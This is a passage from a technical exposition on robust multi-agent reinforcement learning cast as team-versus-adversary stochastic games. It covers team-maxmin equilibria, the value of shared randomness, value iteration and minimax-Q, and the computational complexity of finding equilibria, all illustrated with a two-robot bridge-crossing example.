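It cannot be higher because $\sqrt{xy}$ is at most $\tfrac{x+y}{2}$ and $\sqrt{(1-x)(1-y)}$ is at most $1-\tfrac{x+y}{2}$. These two bounds add up to 1, so at least one of the square roots is at most $\tfrac12$, and its square is at most $\tfrac14$. Two separate fair coins attain $\tfrac14$.

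If the adversary has to commit first, the robots do not need to randomize. They both go to the bridge that is more likely to be open and succeed at least half the time. The adversary can therefore hold the team to $\tfrac12$ but no lower, while the team can guarantee only $\tfrac14$. The difference of $\tfrac14$ is the duality gap, and no saddle point exists while it is positive. The minimax theorem does not apply here because it requires each side's set of policies to be convex, and the team's set is not. An equal mixture of "both north" and "both south" requires a shared coin, and the robots cannot reproduce it with separate coins.

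von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution for teams of this kind. A team-maxmin policy is a set of independent policies, one for each member, with the highest guaranteed return:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\min_{\sigma}\;V(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n,\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the adversary's policy and $V$ the team's expected return. The members may agree on the policies beforehand, but each must make its own random draws.

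### Good and worthless equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than a saddle point between the whole team and the adversary, because it rules out only changes that one player makes alone. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, define it for stochastic games in which the members share one reward and a single adversary has the opposite interest. Write $\pi$ for the members' policies together and $\pi_{-k}$ for everyone's but member $k$'s. Then $(\pi,\sigma)$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium if

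$$V(\pi_k',\pi_{-k},\sigma)\le V(\pi,\sigma)+\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi,\sigma')\ge V(\pi,\sigma)-\varepsilon$$

for every member $k$, every alternative $\pi_k'$ and every alternative $\sigma'$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the equilibrium is exact.

The two-bridges game has only three exact equilibria. In the first, each robot chooses a bridge by tossing its own fair coin and the adversary closes each bridge half the time, for a value of $\tfrac14$. In the second, both robots always go north and the adversary always closes the north bridge. The value is 0, but neither robot gains by switching to the south bridge, because crossing alone earns nothing. The third is the same with south in place of north. Unlike saddle points, these equilibria are not interchangeable. If one robot follows the northern equilibrium and the other the southern one, they go to different bridges.

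Even the value of 0 is a guarantee. In any equilibrium, the adversary already plays the reply to the team's policies that lowers the team's return most, so no other adversary behaviour can push the return below the equilibrium value. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, the return can fall at most $\varepsilon$ below that value. An equilibrium between players with unrelated goals gives no such guarantee, because the opponents' best replies serve their own interests, and a change in their behaviour could lower the team's return much more.

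Every equilibrium value is the guarantee of some independent policy, so none can exceed the team-maxmin value. Von Stengel and Koller proved that a team-maxmin policy always belongs to an equilibrium, which is therefore the team's best. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a short proof that also covers continuous actions. The proof starts from a team-maxmin policy and adds up the gains each member would get by changing policy while the others stay put. If some set of changes gave a positive total whatever the adversary did, all members could move a tiny step towards those changes at once. The side effects of moving together shrink with the square of the step, so a small enough step would raise the team's guarantee, which is impossible because it is already the highest. By the minimax theorem, the adversary must therefore have a reply against which no member can gain by changing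 alone.

If each robot picks a bridge by flipping its own fair coin, the team's success rate is $\tfrac14$ however the adversary divides its closures between the bridges, but only an even split is an equilibrium. If the adversary closed the north bridge 60% of the time, one robot could raise the team's success rate to 0.30 by always going south. The even split holds the robots to $\tfrac14$ only if they don't change strategy together. If both always went south, they would succeed half the time.

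Kalogiannis and colleagues extend the link between guarantees and equilibria to stochastic games. They start with a team policy whose worst-case return small changes can't noticeably improve, and construct an adversary policy that forms an approximate equilibrium with it. The team policy need not be good. For example, "both robots always go north" qualifies because a small deviation by one robot gains nothing.

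A method that finds some Nash equilibrium may therefore find a useless one. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) show in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* that the ratio between the best and the worst equilibrium value can be infinite even with two team members, two actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1, as in the two-bridges game. Computing the best equilibrium is NP-hard, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) note in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*.

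### What a shared coin is worth

The robots can close the gap by tossing one coin together and hiding the result from the adversary. In Farina's description, the members write several complete plans before the game that specify every member's actions, put each plan in its own envelope, and draw one envelope at random. They can do the draw without meeting by seeding the same random number generator with a common clock reading. If they also have the same observations, this correlated play makes the team equivalent to a single controller, and the guarantee in the bridge game returns to $\tfrac12$.

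The coin must stay hidden from the adversary. If the adversary sees it and the robots follow it, the adversary closes the chosen bridge and the team earns nothing, so the robots would do better to ignore the coin and accept $\tfrac14$. Secrecy is easy when the adversary only represents model error, since friction and payload do not depend on the robots' random seed, but the seed is worth protecting against a real attacker.

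When teammates' rewards differ, a member may prefer to ignore the signal that correlates the team's actions. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) therefore requires the team's joint play to be a correlated equilibrium, in which no member gains by departing from its recommended action.

The loss from playing without a shared coin can grow quickly with the size of the team. Basilico and colleagues prove that, when payoffs are not negative, a team of $k$ members with $m$ actions each can get at most $m^{k-1}$ times as much from correlated play as from the best independent play, and that some games reach this limit. With two robots and two bridges, the factor is 2. With ten robots and five bridges, only one of which the adversary leaves open, a shared draw succeeds one time in five and independent draws succeed about once in ten million, a factor of $5^9$,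 or nearly two million.

Turning a correlated policy into an independent one by having each robot randomize separately, with its own action probabilities from the correlated policy, can fail badly. Suppose a joint crossing gives a reward of 99 in the north and 1 in the south. The best correlated policy sends both robots north only 1% of the time, which makes the expected reward the same whichever bridge the adversary targets. If each robot independently goes north 1% of the time, both go north only 0.01% of the time.

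| Policy | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|
| One shared coin, north 1% of the time | 0.99 |
| Separate coins, each north 1% of the time | 0.0099 |
| One robot north 1% of the time, the other 50% | 0.495 |
| Separate coins, each north 9.1% of the time | 0.83 |

If two members each choose the north bridge independently with probability 1%, they both choose it on only about one trip in ten thousand. The third policy in the table comes from Basilico and colleagues' method, in which one member keeps its own action probabilities from the original policy and the others choose uniformly among the actions they ever use in it. Each joint action then keeps at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of its original probability, which proves the bound. The last policy in the table, the team-maxmin policy, recovers most of the loss.

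Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, measure the loss as a difference rather than a ratio and allow the opponent to be a team as well. They define each side's defensive gap as the amount it loses when its members must randomise independently instead of sharing randomness hidden from the opponent. The duality gap is the sum of the two defensive gaps. A single adversary has no teammates to coordinate with, so its defensive gap is zero and the duality gap equals the protagonists' defensive gap.

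Schulman and Vazirani express the gap as a fraction of the largest absolute payoff in the game. If the shared-coin value is 0 and each of the $k$ members has two actions, the team's gap is at most $1-2^{1-k}$. The bridge game reaches this bound if a failed crossing has payoff $-1$ instead of 0. The value is then 0 with a shared coin and $-\tfrac12$ with separate coins. For ten members the bound is 0.998, so using separate coins can turn an even game into an almost certain loss. Schulman and Vazirani constructed their worst-case games specifically to make the gap large, and they leave open which natural conditions keep it small.

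### What each side observes

So far, neither robot has known anything the other didn't. Suppose now that before each crossing, one robot's battery is low with probability one half, and that with a low battery it can cross only the north bridge. That robot knows whether its battery is low, while the other robot and the adversary know only the probability. The robots can stay silent, send an encrypted message about the battery, or send the message unencrypted.

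- If they stay silent, the first robot goes north when its battery is low and south when it isn't, and its partner tosses a coin. To everyone else the first robot's choice looks like a fair coin toss, so the guarantee is $\tfrac14$.
- With an encrypted message, both robots go north when the battery is low and south when it isn't. The battery now serves as a hidden shared coin, and the guarantee is $\tfrac12$.
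- If the adversary overhears the message, it closes the north bridge whenever the battery is low, and the team earns nothing. On the other trips the robots can still guarantee $\tfrac14$, which makes $\tfrac18$ on average.

Encryption is thus worth paying for if a message costs less than $\tfrac14$, and an open message is worse than none.

*Optimal Communication and Control Strategies for a Multi-Agent System* (Kartik, Sudhakara et al., 2022) solves a general problem of this type for two agents. Each agent observes its own local state, and everyone observes a global state that the adversary influences. At every step, the agents first decide whether to incur a penalty to exchange their local states. Messages can get lost with a probability that depends on the global state, and the adversary may overhear some or all of what gets through. All three players then choose their control actions.

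The common-information method divides what each agent knows into a part that all players share and a private remainder. It then introduces an imaginary coordinator who knows only the shared part. The coordinator can't tell the robot with the battery problem where to go, because it doesn't know the charge, but it can give the robot a rule such as "north if low, otherwise south". The coordinator also keeps a belief, a probability distribution over everything private given what is shared. This belief replaces the state in a dynamic program, which works backwards from the final step to find, for each belief, the rules that minimise the team's cost against the adversary's worst action. In practice, each agent can work out the rules itself from the shared information, so no actual coordinator is needed.

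The method requires that the adversary have no private information, so each agent must know everything the adversary knows, including the adversary's past actions. The belief then depends only on the rules the team has chosen. Kartik and colleagues also prove that an agent can discard its past local states and actions and use only its current local state and what both agents know, which shrinks the search considerably.

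The condition is reasonable in the bridge game because the robots find out which bridge was closed. It is much less natural when the adversary represents a hidden parameter, such as a motor that is weaker than the model assumes, because the adversary knows something the team doesn't. Kartik and colleagues do not analyze adversaries with private information.

The total the robots can guarantee also depends on what the adversary sees. Suppose they cross repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.9, and see which bridge each of them took. Tossing separate coins on every trip guarantees a total of 2.5, and tossing a new shared coin, hidden from the adversary, on every trip guarantees 5. If the adversary sees neither the robots' moves nor their results, the robots can toss separate coins on the first trip and then both take the first robot's bridge on every later trip. This guarantees 4.75, because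 the first robot's initial choice serves as a shared coin. An adversary that saw the first trip would close that bridge from then on.

### When observations are false

Shapley's equation assumes that both players see the true state, so that they can solve each state's game separately. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies a team setting where this assumption fails, called a state-adversarial Markov game. The agents share a reward, but each has its own adversary, which knows the true state and shows the agent a false one from a permitted set. Each agent acts on the state it is currently shown.

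The difficulty arises even with a single robot. Suppose chance, rather than the adversary, closes one bridge, and the robot has a sensor that reports which. The adversary can make the sensor give either report, whichever bridge is closed. Always going south earns 1 if the north bridge is closed and 0 if the south bridge is, and always going north earns the reverse. No policy does best in both states, so no policy is optimal in the usual sense of being best from every state.

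There is also no Nash equilibrium here that holds in every state. The robot's policy would have to be a best reply in both states to the way the adversary sets the sensor. That is possible only if the robot can infer the state from the sensor's reports, and then the adversary would gain by scrambling them. Han and colleagues prove by counterexample that state-adversarial games can lack both solutions. The agents and adversaries have an equilibrium within any one state, but equilibria for different states may conflict, and the agents cannot tell the states apart.

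Their alternative is to maximise the average of the worst-case values, weighted by the probability of starting in each state:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{s}\Pr(s_0=s)\;\min_{\chi}V_{\pi,\chi}(s),$$

where $\chi$ is the adversaries' joint policy for choosing false states. They call a policy that attains this maximum a robust agent policy, and they prove that one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof avoids equilibrium altogether. The objective is a single number that varies continuously with the policy, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.

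The weights now affect the answer. If the north bridge is the closed one 70% of the time, the robust agent policy is to always go south, for a worst-case average of 0.7. If the figure is 40%, the robot should always go north. A designer who wanted protection in both states would choose a fair coin, which earns $\tfrac12$ in each but lowers the average. In an ordinary robust decision process with a rectangular set, the designer doesn't face this choice, because one policy is best from every starting state.

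### Objections to maximin

All of these solutions rank policies by their worst case. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, object that the worst case may be hopeless for every policy. If the adversary can close both bridges, it does, so every policy guarantees 0 and maximin ranks a sensible policy no higher than a foolish one.

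They propose changing the adversary's goal. Write $R(\pi,\psi)$ for the team's return in an environment $\psi$ and $V^*(\psi)$ for the highest return that any policy could achieve there. The adversary picks $\psi$ to maximise

$$-\alpha\,R(\pi,\psi)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the maximin adversary. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the adversary maximises regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, so it gains nothing from creating an impossible environment. At $\alpha=0$ it looks for the environment with the highest achievable return.

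If the robots in the bridge game share a hidden fair coin, the adversary gets 0 for closing both bridges and $1-\tfrac32\alpha$ for closing one. It therefore leaves a bridge open as long as $\alpha$ is below $\tfrac23$, and the coin is again the best policy. A higher $\alpha$ can reward the team for playing a worse policy, solely because of the adversary's artificial goal. At $\alpha=0.8$, the adversary responds to a fair coin by closing both bridges, but if the robots go north only 24% of the time, it closes just the south one, and the team earns 0.24 instead of 0. The designer also has to estimate $V^*$, for which Huang and colleagues train an additional agent.

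Minimising regret can lead to a different choice from maximin even when no environment is hopeless. In the earlier load-carrying example, suppose the drop probability can rise from 0.10 to 0.20 for moving fast and from 0.05 to 0.075 for moving slowly. The worst-case values are 10.71 for fast and 11.94 for slow, so maximin favours slow. But the maximum regret is 3.08 for fast and 3.85 for slow, so of these two policies regret favours fast. Compared with slow, fast guarantees 1.23 less but returns 2.00 more if the nominal model is right. Maximin is the better choice for a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum return, such as when failure would be expensive. If the set contains extreme models that nobody considers likely, shrinking the set is a more direct remedy than changing the adversary's goal.

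Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, to the use of Nash equilibrium, because designers fix the team's policy before the environment responds. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower plays its best reply. If the follower always has exactly one best reply, the leader does at least as well as in the best Nash equilibrium. The order makes no difference when a central controller runs the team and the payoff is zero-sum, but it matters for independent robots. When the whole team leads, it picks the independent policies with the best worst case, called the team-maxmin policy, and secures $\tfrac14$ in the bridge example. If the robots look only for a policy from which no single robot can gain by deviating alone, they may end up with 0.

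## Solving the game by dynamic programming, and what joint states and actions cost

When the team acts as one player, either through a central controller or by using shared randomness that the adversary can't see, Shapley's equation determines the robust value. A designer can solve the equation by starting with an estimate of the value and repeatedly substituting it into the equation to get a better one. This takes seconds for a few thousand states, but for a team of ten robots the tables of joint states and actions are too large to store.

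### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any estimate $v_0$ of the state values, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the following pass.

1. For each joint state $s$, build a matrix with one row per joint action $a$ and one column per adversary action $b$. The entries are $M_s(a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v_k(s')$.
2. Solve this matrix game with a linear program.
3. Set $v_{k+1}(s)$ to the value of the game.

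If the adversary moves after seeing the joint action, step 2 needs no linear program. The designer takes the smallest entry in each row and then the largest of these minima.

Every pass shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$, for the same reason that Shapley's equation has only one solution. If two estimates $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the matrices built from them differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every entry. Let $x$ be the team's optimal distribution for the matrix built from $w$. Against any column, $x$ earns at most $\gamma d$ less in the matrix built from $v$, so the value of that game is at least the value of the other minus $\gamma d$. Exchanging $v$ and $w$ gives the opposite bound, and the new estimates therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$. Now let $w$ be the true value $v^\star$, which a pass leaves unchanged. After $k$ passes,

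$$\max_s|v_k(s)-v^\star(s)|\;\le\;\gamma^k\,\max_s|v_0(s)-v^\star(s)|.$$

Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes at $\gamma=0.9$, 688 at 0.99, and 6,905 at 0.999. As Grand-Clément notes, most algorithms for discounted problems need more computation as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. The designer can tell when to stop without knowing $v^\star$, because if no state's estimate changes by more than $\delta$ in a pass, the new estimate is within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value, or $9\delta$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

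Convergence is often faster than the bound guarantees. In the warehouse variant where a delivery through the south corridor ends the day, $\gamma$ is $\tfrac12$ and the true value at the depot is $3-\sqrt5\approx0.7639$. Successive passes starting from zero give 0.5000, 0.6786, 0.7371 and 0.7556. The error falls to about 31% of its previous size on each pass instead of 50%, because under optimal play 38% of trips end the game and so have no future value.

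### Policy iteration

Policy iteration keeps a policy for the team rather than an estimate of the values. In each round, the designer fixes the team's policy and solves the adversary's decision process, which gives the return that the policy guarantees from each state. The designer then uses these returns to build the matrix games of Shapley's equation and replaces the policy with the team's optimal distributions for those games.

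The guarantee never falls from one round to the next. With the old guarantees as future values, the new distribution earns at least the old guarantee in each state. Applying this repeatedly shows that it earns at least as much over the whole game. By the same argument, policy iteration needs no more rounds than value iteration started from the same values. In the warehouse variant, a team that starts by tossing a fair coin does much better.

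| Round | Value iteration's estimate | Guarantee of the current policy in policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.6667 |
| 2 | 0.6786 | 0.7500 |
| 3 | 0.7371 | 0.7619 |
| 4 | 0.7556 | 0.7636 |
| 5 | 0.7614 | 0.7639 |

Each round takes more computation, however, because the designer has to solve a whole decision process for the adversary. A variant that takes less computation per round holds both sides' policies fixed and only solves the linear equations for their values, but it can cycle among the same policies forever.

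### Minimax-Q

Value iteration and policy iteration both need the transition probabilities. Littman's minimax-Q, which earlier produced the more robust soccer players, replaces them with experience. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ for every combination of joint state, joint action and adversary action. After the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, earn $r$ and arrive in $s'$, the update is

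$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\,Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{val}$ is the value of the matrix game with entries $Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)$. Every update therefore needs the value of a matrix game, usually from a linear program.

Szepesvári and Littman later proved that these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided the players keep trying every combination of state and actions and the learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly. The proof relies on the contraction shown above, with random sampling error averaging out as $\alpha$ shrinks. The opponent does not have to play well during training, because the update uses the value of the matrix game rather than the opponent's actual strategy.

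Convergence can still take a long time. The table for Littman's soccer game has 19,000 entries, so a million training steps, spread evenly, would update each entry about 53 times. The rule also requires the learner to observe $b$. A team in the field rarely sees the model error that $b$ represents, so designers normally run minimax-Q in a simulator that contains the adversary.

### Counting joint states and actions

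The ten robots on 100 cells have $10^{20}$ joint states, with $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in each. Storing one eight-byte value per joint state would take 800 million terabytes. A computer that updated a trillion states per second would need about three years for one pass and two centuries for 66. That assumes it could solve each state's game in a single operation, but each game is a linear program with almost ten million variables.

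Some of this growth comes from a redundant description of the state. If no two robots can share a cell, there are $6.3\times10^{19}$ joint states. If the robots are also interchangeable, only the set of occupied cells matters, and the count falls to $1.7\times10^{13}$. Even then, a pass that evaluates every joint action once in every state would take $1.7\times10^{20}$ evaluations.

Letting the robots choose one after another within a step does not help either. Each choice then has only five options, but the planner must consider every sequence of earlier choices, and each joint state has 2,441,406 of these, counting the empty sequence.

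An optimal mixture needs few joint actions when the adversary's choice has few dimensions. So a planner can start with a few joint actions, solve the small matrix game, add the joint action that does best against the adversary's current mixture, and repeat until no addition improves the value. This avoids the large linear program but still requires a search over nearly ten million joint actions, unless the rewards and transitions have structure that simplifies the search.

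If the robots have to randomise independently, the problem in each state is no longer linear, a difficulty the next section takes up.

### The adversary's moves

The matrix can have as many columns as rows, because a polytope uncertainty set adds one column for each of its corners. For example, if 50 unknown parameters enter the next-state probabilities linearly, each within its own interval, the set has $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$, even though 100 inequalities describe it completely.

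The designer can avoid listing the corners by using linear programming duality. For a fixed team distribution $x$, the adversary solves a linear program, minimising a linear function over the polytope. The minimum equals the maximum of a dual linear program with one variable per inequality. Since the team is also maximising, the designer can merge the two problems into a single program over $x$ and the dual variables. Its size depends on the 100 inequalities, not on the $10^{15}$ corners.

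For the standard uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and action, the designer can quickly find the worst case of each joint action. For example, if three possible next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the nominal expected value is 6.8.

- For a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the expected value falls to 5.8. If the radius exceeds the probability of the best state, the adversary goes on to the next best. When rewards do not depend on the next state, one sort of the states by value serves every joint action in the pass.
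- For a contamination set with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it falls to 6.12. The designer has to find the lowest value only once per pass.
- For a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\rho$, the worst case is $\max_{\beta>0}\big[-\beta\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')e^{-v(s')/\beta}-\beta\rho\big]$.

With $10^{20}$ joint states, even finding the state with the lowest value is computationally infeasible. Total variation and contamination sets also let the adversary send a robot across the grid in one step. Limiting the errors to states the robots could reach in one move removes both problems.

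### Exact complexity as of December 2026

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of its input, which here is the whole table of rewards and transition probabilities, counting every digit. The table grows exponentially with the number of robots, so a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games still takes time exponential in the number of robots. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if, in addition, the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound that does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

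Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) proved in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that, for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, the two-player form of policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the players take turns. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in total, the number of iterations is at most proportional to $\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$. This result covers an adversary that replies to each joint action, if it has a short list of replies. Policy iteration is also strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor for robust decision processes, according to the survey of earlier work in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026).

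When the discount factor is part of the input, the number of passes value iteration needs can grow exponentially with the input's length. Fifty binary digits are enough to write $\gamma=1-2^{-50}$, but value iteration then needs about $8\times10^{15}$ passes to reduce the error a thousandfold. Asadi and colleagues also cite a lower bound for standard policy iteration that is exponential in the number of states, even for a problem with a single agent and deterministic transitions.

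Such worst cases may disappear when the rewards change slightly. In work from October 2026, Asadi and colleagues let an adversary choose the hardest rewards and then add a little random noise to each. Variants of policy iteration then solve turn-based games without chance moves in polynomial time on average, for both discounted and long-run average payoffs. This result is of limited use for robust control, where chance is nearly always present. An earlier lower bound shows that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on decision processes with chance, even after such noise is added.

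Another approach uses only the contraction property. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, keep a cube that is certain to contain the vector of true values. In each round they move one face inwards along every coordinate, shortening each side to seven eighths of its length. The sides shrink a thousandfold in 52 rounds at any discount factor. The hard part is deciding which faces can move without excluding the solution. This takes their method quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm solves turn-based games exactly and approximates the values of Shapley's simultaneous-move games. Independently, in a preprint dated October 5, OpenAI gave a quasipolynomial algorithm for turn-based games with chance and average payoff.

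Soleymani and Farina called a fully polynomial algorithm for such contractions a central open problem. One followed within weeks from OpenAI's proof, on November 24, 2026, that linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier guarantees allowed the number of operations to grow with the number of digits in the data. The new theorem applies directly to the matrix game in each state and to any discounted decision process without an opponent, since the whole process can be written as one linear program. The same formulation of a stochastic game is not linear, because its constraints multiply the team's probabilities by the unknown future values.

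The proof turned out to be more useful for games than the theorem. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapted its central construction to find approximate fixed points of any map that never increases the largest difference between corresponding coordinates of two vectors. The running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates and the number of digits of accuracy. With the reductions that Soleymani and Farina list, this gives polynomial-time algorithms for turn-based stochastic games, either with average payoff or with the discount factor as input. It also gives polynomial-time approximation of the values of simultaneous-move discounted games. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games among the month's advances.

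The fixed-point method needs only to evaluate the map, so it also suits robust control. A designer can evaluate the robust Bellman equation for a polytope with $10^{15}$ corners by solving one merged linear program per state, without writing out the matrix game. The method has little practical use so far. The proven bound on the number of evaluations grows as the sixtieth power of the number of states and is already about $10^{18}$ for a two-state game. Value iteration remains the sensible choice unless $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1.

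A separate question is whether turn-based games with chance have a strongly polynomial algorithm at every discount factor. Lu and colleagues give one for games without chance and one for games with a fixed number $k$ of positions where chance moves, under both discounted and average payoffs. The operation count is $N^{O(2^k)}$, where $N$ measures the size of the game. In a model of uncertain robots, chance usually moves after every joint action, so $k$ is about as large as the table.

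When players move simultaneously, the value of a game can be irrational even if all rewards and probabilities are rational, and no faster algorithm changes this. The value of the warehouse variant, for example, is $3-\sqrt5$. An exact answer must therefore be given as an equation that the value solves, and a numerical answer can only be an approximation. For simultaneous-move games with objectives such as returning to the loading bay again and again, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) provides interval bounds that check a guessed strategy to within $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time, but do not find the strategy.

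### Average reward

A designer of robots that run around the clock has no natural reason to discount future rewards, and may prefer to maximise the long-run average reward per step. This criterion depends heavily on whether the team can recover from errors. In the load-carrying example, every policy eventually drops the load for good, so moving fast and moving slowly have the same average reward of zero.

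Suppose instead that the robots need ten steps to pick up a dropped load. An action with reward $r$ and drop probability $q$ then earns an average of $r/(1+10q)$ per step. Under the nominal model, moving fast earns 1.50 and moving slowly earns 1.33. In the worst case they earn 0.75 and 1.00, so the robust choice is again to move slowly.

Without recovery, an equilibrium in stationary policies may not exist under this criterion. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, construct a game with two opposed players, three states and two actions that has none, because a slight change in the players' policies can let the adversary abruptly trap them in a different group of states. They prove that an equilibrium exists if every state remains reachable from every other under all policies and all models in the set, as in the version with ten-step recovery.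 An equilibrium also exists under a weaker condition that lets some policies confine the system to part of the state space.

Their game differs from that of a single team against nature because each player guards against its own worst model. Suppose a robot team and a real opponent who places the cleaning machine both know that a trip through the free corridor succeeds with probability between 0.8 and 1. The team assumes 0.8, so it can guarantee a success rate of 0.4 by tossing a coin. The opponent assumes 1, so it can guarantee only that the team's success rate is at most 0.5. These guarantees differ, with or without discounting, even though the players' rewards are exactly opposed. When nature is the only adversary, a single player chooses the model, so this gap does not arise.

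To compute an average-reward solution, a designer can solve the discounted game with $\gamma$ close to 1, which Roch and Wang prove approximates the average-reward equilibria. In the example with ten-step recovery, $(1-\gamma)$ times the worst-case discounted value at $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.78 for fast and 1.03 for slow, near the averages of 0.75 and 1.00. But Lu and colleagues cite a result that in other games the required discount factor can be exponentially close to 1, even with one player and a single chance position. Value iteration would then need exponentially many passes.

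## The difficulty of finding an equilibrium when team members act independently

If ten robots with five moves each randomise independently, the team's policy needs fifty probabilities in each joint state, whereas a joint policy needs nearly ten million. The number of probabilities grows with the sum of the robots' action counts instead of the product, and the robots need no shared source of randomness. However, the linear program for each state's matrix game no longer works, because the team's return now contains products of its members' probabilities.

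In the two-bridges game, when the adversary closes each bridge half the time, the robots succeed half the time if both always go north or both always go south, but only a quarter of the time if each tosses its own coin. Their success rate therefore dips between two good policies. Linear programming and related methods rely on functions without such dips. Because of the dips, a team that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck even though better policies exist.

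### Problems that always have a solution

The class P contains the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Problems are usually NP-hard because it is difficult to tell whether a solution exists, as with the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so this difficulty doesn't arise when the task is to find any equilibrium. Theorists therefore classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist.

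Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with unrelated payoffs is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This class is defined by a search problem on a network of one-way links, in which each point has at most one link in and one link out, and a short program computes any point's neighbours. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the path cannot run for ever or return to its start. If each point is named by 100 binary digits, the network has about $10^{30}$ points, and every known method can take time exponential in the number of digits.

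In the class PLS, every point has a score, a short program proposes a better neighbour, and the task is to find a point that the program cannot improve. CLS contains exactly the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical CLS problem, a network of paths along which a score always rises. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

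Most researchers believe that CLS is smaller than PPAD and that neither lies within P. Nobody has proved either claim, and a proof that PPAD lies outside P would imply that P differs from NP.

### How hard each kind of game is

Anagnostides and colleagues filled the last large gap in the classification of one-shot team games in June 2026.

| Players | What to find | Difficulty | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
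| One against one | Saddle point | In P | Exact |
| Two or more against one | Any Nash equilibrium | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| Two or more against two or more | Any Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Error of one over a polynomial |
| Two or more against one | Team-maxmin policy | NP-hard | Approximation is hard too |

A team of two with no adversary can easily find an equilibrium by picking the best entry in its payoff table. With many members the table is too long to read, and Babichenko and Rubinstein (2021) proved that finding an equilibrium is then CLS-hard. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas et al., 2025) shows that adding a single adversary makes the problem CLS-hard even for a team of two.

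Their proof starts from a two-player game with identical payoffs in which both players must use the same mixed strategy. Finding such an equilibrium was already known to be CLS-complete. The adversary enforces the matching strategies with side bets, which the 2026 proof also uses. For each action, it may bet that one team member plays it more often than the other, or decline to bet. If the stake is 1,000 and the members go north with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the right bet earns the adversary 100 on average, so the members do better to match each other. Once they match, the bets are worth nothing on average and leave the original game's payoffs unchanged.

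An exact equilibrium cannot always be written using fractions. The 2025 work includes a game between two team members and one adversary in which the only equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

### Why a second adversary makes the problem harder

The proof for two against two builds on a general result about min-max optimisation. Each side chooses its own numbers between 0 and 1, one to minimise a smooth function and the other to maximise it. The task is to find a point where neither side can do better by slightly changing its numbers. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that this task is PPAD-hard even when neither side's choices restrict the other's. Earlier hardness proofs needed such a restriction.

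Hardness proofs for ordinary games often use payoffs that reward one player for imitating another. This fails in a zero-sum setting, where rewarding one player for imitating also rewards the other for escaping. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two PPAD-hard problems. The first is to find consistent values in a logic circuit with loops. The second is to find a resting point of a linear force field in a box, meaning a point where the force is zero or pushes only against the walls.

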